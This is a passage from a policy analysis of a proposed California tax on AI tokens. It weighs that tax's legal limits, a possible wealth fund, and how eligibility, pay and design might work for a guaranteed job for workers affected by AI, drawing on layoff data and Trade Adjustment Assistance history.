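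A lot depends on which offline products or services count as similar to a token. Suppose a company pays an AI model to do its bookkeeping. California does not charge sales tax on a human bookkeeper's services, so an AI company could argue that the state taxes the online version and exempts the offline one. The state could answer that nothing offline resembles a language model. But Steyer's case for the tax was that AI does work people used to do, and an AI company's lawyers would cite that against the state. The state would have a stronger case if it also taxed companies that run models on their own computers, since then it would not be singling out online sales. Mark Cuban's version, which exempts those companies, would be harder to defend.

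The US Constitution sets another limit. Under a test from the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady*, a state can tax interstate business only if the business has a substantial connection to the state and the tax is fairly divided among states, does not discriminate against interstate commerce, and fairly relates to what the state provides. The connection would be easy to show because the Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* in 2018 that a seller does not need a physical presence in a state to owe tax there.

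Dividing the tax fairly among states would take more care. Suppose California taxes tokens that companies either produce in the state or sell to customers there, and Nevada adopts the same law. A company that produces $100 of tokens in California would pay both states if it sold them to a Nevada casino, but only California if it sold them to a restaurant in Oakland. Courts tend to reject a tax that, if every state adopted it, would penalize interstate sales in this way. Taxing only sales to customers in California would avoid the problem.

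The nearest legal test is Maryland's 2021 tax on digital advertising. Large companies pay between 2.5% and 10% of what they earn from digital ads in the state, at a rate that depends on their worldwide revenue. In October 2022 a county judge struck down the tax, partly because it discriminated against internet business and interfered with interstate commerce. Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in May 2023 because the companies had not first gone through the state's tax appeals process. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that one part of the law, which barred companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, violated the companies' freedom of speech. By then Maryland had been defending the tax for more than four years, and no appeals court had decided whether the tax itself was legal.

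If California's tax had followed the same course, the state would have been collecting money that it might have to return. If it lost in court after collecting $420 million a year for four years, it could owe about $1.7 billion plus interest. The state could keep the revenue in stocks and bonds until the courts ruled, but it couldn't recover money already spent on care workers' wages. This is one of the better arguments for saving the revenue in the early years.

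President Trump created another obstacle on December 11, 2025, when he signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. An executive order can't cancel a state law, which takes a court or Congress, and this one mainly concerns regulation, not taxes. California never passed a token tax. If it had, the federal government could have challenged it directly in federal court, while a private company would generally have had to go through the state's own process first, as in Maryland.

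### Saving the money or spending it

A sovereign wealth fund invests surplus revenue (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). To last, it can spend only a small part of its value each year. A fund that receives $10 billion and pays out 4% has $400 million to spend that year. At $100,000 per job, the round figure used earlier, that pays for 4,000 jobs, while spending the whole $10 billion would pay for 100,000.

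The gap between the yearly payout and the yearly deposit closes slowly. Suppose the state deposits the same amount, D, every year, pays out a share, p, of the fund, and earns just enough above inflation to cover the payout. After n years the fund holds nD and pays out pnD. The payout equals one year's deposit when n = 1/p, which is 25 years at a payout rate of 4% and 20 years at 5%. The table assumes a 4% payout rate and a token tax that raises $420 million a year.

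| Use of the tax | Jobs in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all of it | 4,200 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Save half | 2,184 | 2,940 | 4,200 | 5,460 |
| Save all of it | 168 | 1,680 | 4,200 | 6,720 |

Saving the tax revenue eventually pays out more than spending it as it comes in, but someone who loses a job in 2029 can't wait until the 2050s. The case for saving is stronger if the tax might stop raising much money, for example because AI prices collapse or companies switch to models they run themselves. A fund would then keep paying, while a program that had spent everything would have to close or find other money.

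Tom Steyer's May plan would use token tax revenue to "support the creation of" the wealth fund and also earmark money from the same tax for the California Jobs Initiative. The plan doesn't specify how the revenue would be split, and it lists housing and clean energy under both. It is also unclear whether the fund was meant to save anything. According to the campaign's press release, the fund would invest in infrastructure and housing, which can earn rents or fees, but also in health care, education and public services, which mostly can't. A fund that paid for those services would soon be empty unless the tax kept refilling it, so it would work like an ordinary state spending account.

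That might have suited a job guarantee better, but it is hard to reconcile with Steyer's remark in San Diego, which Gizmodo quoted, that "We have to have an ownership in this." A token tax brings in cash, so the fund would have to save that cash and buy shares with it to own part of the AI industry.

California also has no surplus to invest. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state expected to spend $18.5 billion more than it collected in 2026–27, and its deficits were expected to stay above $8 billion a year through 2029–30. The office estimated that the state would owe $29 billion from earlier budget fixes by the end of 2026–27. A governor who put billions into a fund while cutting child care would face constant pressure to spend that money on other programs. Some federal proposals avoid this problem by not creating a fund. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden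 of Oregon proposed a new excise tax, with some of the revenue going to help workers displaced by AI.

### Alaska, OpenAI and Sanders

Alaska has split its oil and mineral royalties between saving and spending under a 1976 constitutional amendment. At least a quarter goes into the Permanent Fund, and the legislature can't spend the principal. The rest can pay for schools and roads right away. In recent years state law has limited the yearly draw to about 5% of the fund's average value, and lawmakers divide that money between dividends and public services. Steyer could have copied the one-quarter minimum in one sentence. Saving a quarter of the $420 million would have left $315 million for jobs.

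Alaska's dividend also shows why this kind of payout is poorly suited to funding wages. It fell 60%, from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Bernie Sanders. A job guarantee, by contrast, has to meet its payroll every month, and more people would probably ask for jobs in a recession, when a fund's investments are likely to have lost value.

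In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth." This is closer to Steyer's March plan, which would pay dividends to all Californians, than to his May plan, because it doesn't specifically help people who have lost jobs. Sanders cites the proposal in his bill as evidence that the industry supports a fund. He also cites Anthropic, which had suggested a fund, and Elon Musk, who had suggested only federal checks.

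Sanders went much further than the companies had. His bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the US Treasury until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, with no cash paid by either side, and every existing owner's stake would be cut in half. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations.

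Congress could then spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund might have little cash to pay out, even if it owned trillions of dollars of stock. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, and fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. A token tax would raise cash at once, but the public would own nothing unless the state saved some of the money.

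### Would a part-owner regulate lightly?

A government that owned half the AI industry would have a reason to regulate it less strictly. If a safety rule lowered the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, or $700 billion, the public would lose $35 billion a year in payments and services, assuming a 5% payout. People who received checks would complain to Congress about the rule.

Sanders would use the shares to exert control over the companies. A seven-member commission would vote them and appoint representatives to each company's board. Those representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, as well as financial solvency, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits if this costs shareholders money. Commissioners could not own any stake in the companies, and the commission would have to publish its votes.

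This is a good answer within the boardroom, where a government with half the votes could press a company to delay a dangerous model without waiting for a new law. But the duty falls on the commission and its representatives, not on Congress, which writes the safety laws and would spend the payout. The commission and Congress would have conflicting priorities, and it's hard to say which would prevail.

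A state fund could reduce the conflict by investing broadly. Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies abroad, so its fund depends little on any single industry. If California did the same, a strict AI law would barely affect the fund's value, but it would still affect tax revenue. California would collect more whenever companies used more AI, including to replace workers, and a legislature that relied on the money for jobs might hesitate to slow that down. At $420 million a year, the temptation would be small in a state with a $250 billion General Fund budget, but it would grow with the revenue.

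### How voters treated the billionaire tax

California would now find it hard to copy Sanders's tax on shares. In November 2026 voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on owning personal property, including business interests and financial assets, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 42*. A state tax payable in AI companies' stock would at least lead to a lawsuit. A token tax falls on the use or sale of a service, so Proposition 42 probably doesn't ban it. But the measure also restricts retroactive taxes, so the state would struggle to tax tokens that companies sold before the token tax took effect.

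The billionaires' campaign had promoted Proposition 42 to defeat Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of Californians with more than $1 billion that would have mostly paid for health care. Fortune (2026) reported that Steyer had said in January he would vote for Proposition 40, although he called it "a temporary fix to a permanent, structural problem." The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, while the Legislative Analyst's Office expected tens of billions. About 52% of voters rejected it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

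Opponents of the tax spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Major donors included Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the California Teachers Association also opposed the tax. In June, the union sponsoring the tax had offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but Newsom's office said the tax would still be fundamentally flawed. Political scientist Wesley Hussey told the Associated Press that supporters were unlikely to see such a favorable electorate again soon.

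Californians rejected Proposition 40, but they were not voting against taxes in general. On the same day they indefinitely extended higher rates on incomes above $371,000, the same increase that Brown had won by initiative in 2012. They also refused to make local taxes harder to pass, as CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects* reported. A token tax would have many of the same opponents as Proposition 40, but as a recurring tax on AI sales rather than on personal fortunes, it looks more like the taxes voters kept. A Governor Steyer would also have been campaigning for his own measure, while Newsom campaigned against Proposition 40.

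The AI companies would also have had less at stake than the billionaires, who spent $378 million to avoid a bill of tens of billions. A 3% token tax would cost the whole industry about $420 million a year in California, and companies could pass much of that on to customers. They might still have fought hard, fearing that other states would copy the tax or that California would raise the rate. A rate high enough to pay for hundreds of thousands of jobs would have given them a much stronger reason to spend money opposing it.

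## Who would qualify: deciding whether AI cost someone a job

The wording of the May plan could support several different eligibility rules. Tom Steyer's campaign first said that "every Californian should have the right to a meaningful job." One paragraph later the guarantee covered "every Californian impacted by AI," and on the next page it covered "workers impacted by AI." Common Dreams, summarizing Steyer's interview with WIRED, described a promise to people "displaced by AI," which is narrower still. A displaced worker has lost a job because the work is no longer needed there, so the term excludes people who never got a job.

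### Who is in and who is out

The following four cases are hypothetical. A call-center worker in Fresno loses her job after her employer buys AI software that answers most of its calls. An accounting graduate applies for dozens of junior jobs and gets none, because firms now use AI for that work. A freelance illustrator's income from commissions falls from $60,000 a year to $35,000. A retailer that is short of customers lays off an office worker but tells the press that AI made his job unnecessary.

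| Person | "Displaced by AI" | "Workers impacted by AI" | "Every Californian impacted by AI" | "Every Californian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center worker | In | In | In | In |
| Graduate | Out | Unclear | In, but can't prove it | In |
| Illustrator | Unclear | In | In | In |
| Office worker | Out, unless the state believes the retailer | Same | Same | In |

The strictest reading would exclude young people like the graduate, whose worries Steyer cited when he announced the plan. It is less clear whether the illustrator would qualify, because she had no employer to lay her off and still has some clients. She would probably have to give up those clients to take a full-time public job.

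"Impacted" also covers people who benefit from AI, such as an accountant who uses it every day and earns more as a result. Steyer probably meant people without a good-paying job, since he promised they could "still get" one, but a law would have to make that explicit.

Layoffs that help pay for AI are hard to classify. Technology companies have been cutting staff while spending heavily on AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, told reporters in May that the money for individual jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing those jobs, according to Common Dreams. A recruiter laid off to help fund a data center would qualify if the test were whether she would still have her job without the AI boom, but not if AI had to be doing her work.

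### The claim about 12% of the workforce

To support its claim that AI could already replace 12% of the workforce, the campaign linked to a CNBC article about *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a study by Chopra and colleagues at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Chopra and colleagues broke 923 occupations down into skills, estimated which skills existing AI tools could perform, and added up the wages employers pay for them. The total was 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year, which is not the same as 11.7% of workers. Computing and technology jobs, where the effects of AI were easiest to see, accounted for only 2.2 of the 11.7 percentage points.

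Suppose ten bookkeepers each earn $60,000, and AI can do 12% of each one's work. The index would count $72,000 of exposed wages. AI couldn't replace any of them, because 88% of each job would remain. The employer might reorganize the work and manage with nine people, or keep all ten and take on more clients. Chopra and colleagues did not predict which would happen.

Under the campaign's version, AI could replace about 18 million of the 151 million workers in the study. Employers have blamed AI for about 214,000 job cuts since 2023, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures. Neither number measures how many people would ask a state for a job.

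### What the layoff counts show

Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects employers' layoff announcements each month and sorts them by the reason given. Its count is the most widely quoted measure of jobs lost to AI in the United States.

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
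| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The 2025 figure for AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The totals for both years are in the firm's latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The monthly swings are a reason for caution, because AI can't have displaced 16 times as many people in November as in October. A few large companies announced long-term plans in November, and the report counted each plan's cuts all at once. Procter & Gamble, for example, said that month that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that the report doesn't separate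 layoffs planned for the near future from later ones.

The count also depends on employers' honesty. A company that is losing customers would rather tell investors that it is automating, as the retailer in the example did. Announced cuts for reasons other than AI fell from about 1.1 million to 550,000, while cuts blamed on AI rose by almost 88,000. Some of the fall may be due to employers changing the reason they give, but most of it can't be. A large part came from government, where announced cuts dropped 92%.

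The increase in AI layoffs is probably at least partly real, because the employers citing AI have changed. Andy Challenger said consumer products makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how they work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in any month.

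California employers announced 137,050 job cuts from January to November 2026, according to Blumenfeld. If AI accounted for 21% of them, as it did nationally, about 28,000 people would qualify under the strictest reading, or roughly one in 700 California workers. California's share may be higher, since technology companies lead the national count and many are in the state. The count also leaves out freelancers and most small employers, which rarely announce layoffs.

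### People who were never hired

Most of the jobs lost to AI may be ones that employers never created. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

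The 1.5 million missing jobs are about seven times the number of layoffs that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. The comparison is rough because the 1.5 million figure depends on how long the old trend would have continued. Employers also hired unusually fast after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so hiring might have slowed even without AI. But if AI caused even a third of the missing jobs, a guarantee limited to displaced workers would miss most of the people affected.

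Payroll records provide better evidence of the cause. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They compared workers within the same firm, so a company's general troubles can't explain the difference. The result also held when they left out technology companies, which had hired too many people during the pandemic.

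The unemployment rate doesn't show any of this clearly. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who gives up and goes back to college.

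Even good statistics can't identify the individuals who missed out on a job because of AI. Suppose AI leads a bank to hire 20 trainees a year instead of 50. If 2,000 people applied, nobody can tell which 30 of the rejected applicants the bank would have hired without AI. An eligibility test that required graduates to prove AI was the reason they weren't hired would therefore exclude even those 30.

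### Taking the employer's word

For people who did lose a job, the simplest test is to ask the employer. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws already require large employers to notify the state before a mass layoff. A state could add a question about AI to that notice and, if the employer answered yes, offer a job to every worker listed.

Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, though the state does not guarantee jobs to the workers affected. Employers who tick the box must name the technology, according to National Law Review (2026). Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that in nearly a year the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost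 28,300 workers, and that none of the employers cited AI. If AI had accounted for the same 5% of layoffs in New York as in Challenger's national count for 2025, notices with the box ticked would have covered about 1,300 of those workers.

Two months before the box appeared, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) noted that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI caused job cuts. Admitting it to a state labor department brings an employer bad publicity and no benefit. Employers are more open with investors. Oracle stated in its latest annual report that its use of AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce," according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*.

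On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Giella counts three states that now require such disclosure. California's law left the 60-day notice period, the penalties and the size thresholds unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a note by the employment law firm Littler. The law is too new to have produced useful figures.

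The thresholds leave out a lot of people. New York's law applies to employers with at least 50 full-time workers, and only when they lay off 25 people who make up a third of the staff at one site, or 250 people in total (SHRM, *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*). California's law applies when a site with at least 75 workers lays off at least 50 of them in a month. If the call center in Fresno employed 60 people and replaced 40 of them with AI, California would not require it to file a notice.

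A job guarantee would also change how employers fill in the form. Ticking the box would get their former workers a public job at no cost to the employer. Many would probably tick it for every layoff as a cheap alternative to severance pay, and the retailer in the example certainly would. If the state instead charged employers for each worker they declared, they would leave the box blank, and the call-center worker would lose her claim. Either way, employers' answers would depend more on what those answers cost them than on whether AI caused the layoffs.

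New York's legislature has tried a broader approach. In June 2026 it passed a bill requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August its sponsors and labor leaders were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The state could learn from these reports that a bank had cut its trainee hiring, but not which applicants to help.

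### What happened when Washington tested for cause

In his plan, Steyer compares AI to globalization, which he says left auto and manufacturing workers behind. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program created in 1962, offered workers who lost their jobs to imports extra income support, training and help with moving. It is the best American precedent for a benefit that depends on why someone lost a job. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, a paper for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Leibenluft (2026) traces the program's history and draws lessons for AI.

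The government decided the cause of layoffs once for each group of workers. The workers, their union or their employer filed a petition, and federal officials investigated whether imports had caused the layoffs. If officials approved the petition, each worker in the group could apply for benefits. This takes less work than investigating each worker's case, and it doesn't depend on the employer being willing to tick a box.

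The 1962 law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Over more than six years, officials rejected all 26 petitions they received. In 1974, Congress loosened the standard so that imports only had to contribute importantly to the layoffs, and it gave officials 60 days to decide. The program certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

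The wording would matter just as much for AI. Suppose the call center lays off 100 people, 40 because AI now handles their calls and 60 because a large client left. All 100 answered the same calls, so nobody can tell which 40 were replaced by AI. If AI has to be the major cause of the layoffs, none of the workers qualifies, but if it only has to be an important cause, all 100 do.

Officials also had wide discretion in applying the rules. In 1980 they approved 81% of petitions, covering nearly 700,000 workers. In 1981 and 1982, under President Ronald Reagan, they approved fewer than 15%. Congress cut the allowances in 1981, but Leibenluft attributes the fall in approvals to the administration's harder line. A governor who disliked Steyer's guarantee could likewise have shrunk it without repealing it.

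The program still reached only a small share of the people it was for. Imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, according to an estimate Leibenluft cites. From 2004 to 2006 the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Many who qualified waited months or years for help. Service workers, such as call-center staff, were not eligible until 2009, 47 years after the program began, whatever the reason for their layoffs.

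Evaluations differ on how well the program worked for the people it reached. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. After four years the participants had nearly caught up with them in jobs and pay, but had not made up the income they lost while training. The study covered the Great Recession, and Mathematica acknowledged that participants might have differed from the other workers in ways it couldn't observe.

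The economist Benjamin Hyman found a way around that second problem in 2018. Some federal investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether a group got help depended partly on which investigator it got. Comparing groups with lenient and strict investigators is therefore a little like comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. Hyman found that workers who retrained through the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 in income during training. This study is more convincing because it deals with the differences between participants and other workers and follows them for longer. The variation among investigators also made the test arbitrary, since two workers with the same claim could get different decisions depending on who handled it.

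Neither study can predict the effects of a job guarantee, because the program offered training and income support rather than a job. One part of the program, wage insurance, would have suited the illustrator better than Steyer's plan. From 2009, workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could receive up to $10,000 to cover part of the drop in pay. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just over and just under 50 and found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and paid for itself. California could design something similar for freelancers who lose part of their income to AI, using tax returns to measure the loss.

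Turning people down also hurt the party in power. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, voters punished the president's party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses, and that the effect was larger where officials had refused more workers' applications. A job guarantee with a strict eligibility test could therefore leave people angrier than no guarantee.

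Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, and since then it has served only workers who were already approved. *Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy* (Curnin, Heintze and Johnson, 2021) proposed extending the program to workers displaced by technology. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" program that could expand as need grows.

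Job losses from AI would be harder to investigate than job losses from imports. Governments record imports at the border, and an investigator could ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. The evidence that AI replaced someone is mostly in the employer's files, such as software contracts, call records and staffing plans. Steyer's proposed agency would have needed the power to demand those files.

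### Asking less about the cause

Leibenluft argues that officials spent too much effort keeping ineligible workers out and too little getting eligible ones in. He suggests "presumptive eligibility," under which the government lists high-risk occupations or industries and anyone who loses a job in one of them qualifies automatically. If California listed customer service, the call-center worker would qualify on the day of her layoff, with no petition or investigation.

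A measure like the Iceberg Index would be more useful for drawing up such a list than for counting replaceable workers, because it ranks occupations by how much of their work AI can do. But a high rank doesn't mean employers are cutting jobs, so the state would also need to check payroll data and update the list often. Industries and unions would lobby to have their occupations included. The office worker would probably qualify even though AI had nothing to do with his layoff, which seems acceptable in exchange for a quick decision. The graduate still wouldn't qualify, because he hasn't lost a job.

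California could instead guarantee jobs regardless of why people are out of work, which fits Steyer's statement that every Californian should have a right to a job. In 1973, President Richard Nixon similarly proposed phasing out Trade Adjustment Assistance in favor of better unemployment benefits for everyone. Leibenluft thinks that most help for people displaced by AI should end up universal, because AI is likely to affect so many occupations. He also considers it perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker who loses a job for another reason.

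The cook's claim is hard to rebut on grounds of fairness. The main objection is cost. California has a labor force of roughly 20 million, so at the national unemployment rate of 4% it would have about 800,000 unemployed people, though not all of them would want a public job. AI companies would also object to paying for job losses they did not cause. Steyer could have replied that the tax was meant to give the public a share of AI's gains, not to fine companies for each layoff. But he promoted the guarantee as protection from AI, and a universal guarantee would have been much harder to pay for with a tax on AI alone.

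A waiting period could limit claims without requiring the state to investigate their cause. California could offer a job at once to people who lose work in a listed occupation, and to everyone else after, say, six months of looking for work. The call-center worker would qualify immediately. The graduate and the cook would have to wait, but neither would have to prove that AI was the cause. The illustrator, who still has some work, would need a different kind of help.

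## The jobs: what they would be and what they would cost

Tom Steyer's campaign planned to provide the guaranteed jobs through the California Jobs Initiative. Earmarked token tax money would help pay for work on the electrical grid, clean energy, housing, wildfire prevention, parks and other public services. Steyer would "also support investment" in health care, social services and education, but this wording leaves it unclear whether those jobs would get any of the earmarked money. He would invest heavily in training and apprenticeships as well.

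In its press release, the campaign said the projects would create "hundreds of thousands" of jobs that AI cannot replace. The state government employs roughly 250,000 people outside its universities. If it hired 300,000 more directly, that workforce would more than double.

### A guarantee or an investment program

Under a job guarantee, the number of jobs depends on how many eligible people ask for one. In an investment program, lawmakers set a budget that pays for a certain number of jobs, and employers hire whomever they prefer. Suppose California budgets for 5,000 jobs insulating homes, and 8,000 displaced office workers want one. In an investment program, contractors would hire 5,000 people, many of them experienced builders who never lost a job to AI. Under a guarantee, the state would have to find work for all 8,000 office workers.

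Steyer promised to guarantee jobs, but he described an investment program. He listed projects without reserving any jobs on them for people affected by AI or requiring anyone to hire those people.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, from August 2026, has nearly the same structure as Steyer's proposal. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, a tax on large AI companies would pay for a federal Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools to create jobs in fields such as housing and child care. The grants are competitive, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, so a city could apply and get nothing, and no individual would be entitled to a job.

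Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts has proposed a real guarantee. Her resolution, reintroduced on September 17, 2026, calls for "an enforceable legal right to a quality job" for every person, according to her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). Her office says the resolution goes beyond "a project-based approach," a phrase that fairly describes Steyer's plan.

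Steyer's list of projects would become a guarantee only if a law let eligible people demand a job offer by some deadline and appeal if none came. The law would also have to name an employer that must make the offer when nobody else does. *The Federal Job Guarantee*, a 2018 proposal by economists Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, gives that duty to the US Secretary of Labor. If local projects did not employ everyone who wanted work, the secretary would have to provide more.

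The funding would also have to grow with the number of claims. If the state set aside only a fixed amount, applicants would go on a waiting list once the money ran out.

There is a good case for settling for an investment program instead of a job guarantee. In *How do our job creation recommendations stack up against a job guarantee?*, the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute doubted that progressives had the political strength to pass anything as ambitious as Darity and Hamilton's plan, and wanted them to fight for ordinary job-creation spending in the meantime. Steyer could have made the same argument, but then he could not accurately have called his plan a job guarantee.

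### Minsky's employer of last resort

The economist Hyman Minsky set out the modern version of the idea in a 1986 book. Under his plan, the government would offer a job at a fixed wage to anyone whom no company will hire. More people would take the offer in a recession, and companies would outbid the government and hire them back in a boom. Government spending would therefore rise when private spending falls, without lawmakers having to vote each time. Minsky wanted "to divorce the offer of employment from the profitability of employment" (quoted in Tcherneva's *After the Wreckage*, 2026). For example, a government could hire a park keeper because people want a park, even if the park wouldn't make enough money for a company to hire one.

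The public wage has to be low for the boom half of this cycle to work. The Nation's *The Job Guarantee* describes a version that pays the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour plus legally required benefits. Almost every employer in California already pays more than twice that wage.

AI is a problem for Minsky's design because the pool of public workers shrinks only if companies start hiring again. If a bank permanently automates its back office, an economic recovery won't bring those jobs back. Some of the workers will find other private jobs, but others could stay in the public program for decades.

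Tcherneva spent years promoting a job guarantee as a way to smooth out recessions, but she now considers that argument insufficient. She wants a permanent program that rebuilds public services and forces private employers to offer better terms, and she lists AI among the lasting pressures on workers. In her example, an Uber driver could leave for a public job with regular hours and full benefits, such as delivering meals to older people, so Uber would have to improve its offer. Under Steyer's plan, the driver would first have to show that AI had affected him, perhaps because driverless taxis had taken his customers. A guarantee limited to people affected by AI would therefore do little to raise anyone else's pay.

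The restriction weakens the most common objection, that people would leave private jobs for public ones. *What Is the Federal Jobs Guarantee*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, counts 54 million people earning $15 an hour or less. It warns that if half of the country's low-wage private workers took a guaranteed job at $15 plus benefits, the program could cost $1.6 trillion to $2.24 trillion a year. The Niskanen Center's *The Economics of a Job Guarantee* also expects large numbers of workers to move into public jobs unless employers can afford to raise pay.

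Supporters reply that most employers would match the offer. Wray (2018), in *A Consensus Strategy for a Universal Job Guarantee Program*, cites a simulation in which the federal program peaks at about 15 million workers. He adds that companies that can survive only by paying poverty wages should find another business model or close. The critics' figures seem to overstate likely demand because they assume that most employers would do little to keep their staff, but Wray's reply depends on employers being able to pay more.

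In California, a cashier earning $17 an hour, just above the state minimum of $16.90, would gain $16,640 a year by moving to a full-time public job at $25. That raise would give her a strong reason to quit under a universal guarantee, but she would not qualify under Steyer's because she did not lose her job to AI. A six-month waiting period would also deter her, since she would give up $17,680 in wages while she waited and would need more than a year at the higher pay to make up the loss.

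### What the state would have to decide

Pressley's resolution is the fullest current design to compare with Steyer's. Its jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The other terms in the table come from an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government* (2024). Adopting such a resolution would only express the House's opinion, and Congress would still have to write and fund a law.

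| | Steyer | Pressley | Paul, Darity and Hamilton | Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a job | "Every Californian impacted by AI" | Any adult who wants one | Any adult who wants one | Whomever grant winners hire |
| Minimum pay | "Good-paying" | $25 an hour | $11.83 an hour in 2018 | The applicable minimum wage |
| Hours | Not stated | Full-time or part-time | Full-time or part-time | At least 30 a week |
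| Health insurance | "Benefits" | Same standard as federal employees | Same standard as federal employees | Same standard as federal employees |
| Employer | Not stated | Local projects, through employment offices | State, local and tribal governments | Grant winners |

Full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, which goes much further in Fresno than in San Francisco. Wray would let state and local governments add to the federal wage where living costs are high. Paul, Darity and Hamilton would also vary pay by experience, education and performance, so the average worker in their plan would earn $32,500 a year and the minimum would be $24,600.

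An illustrator who still has some clients could take a public job for 20 hours a week and keep drawing. Casar's 30-hour minimum would make that harder, though it would protect workers from employers who keep hours short to avoid paying for benefits. His bill also requires at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, according to PRIA.

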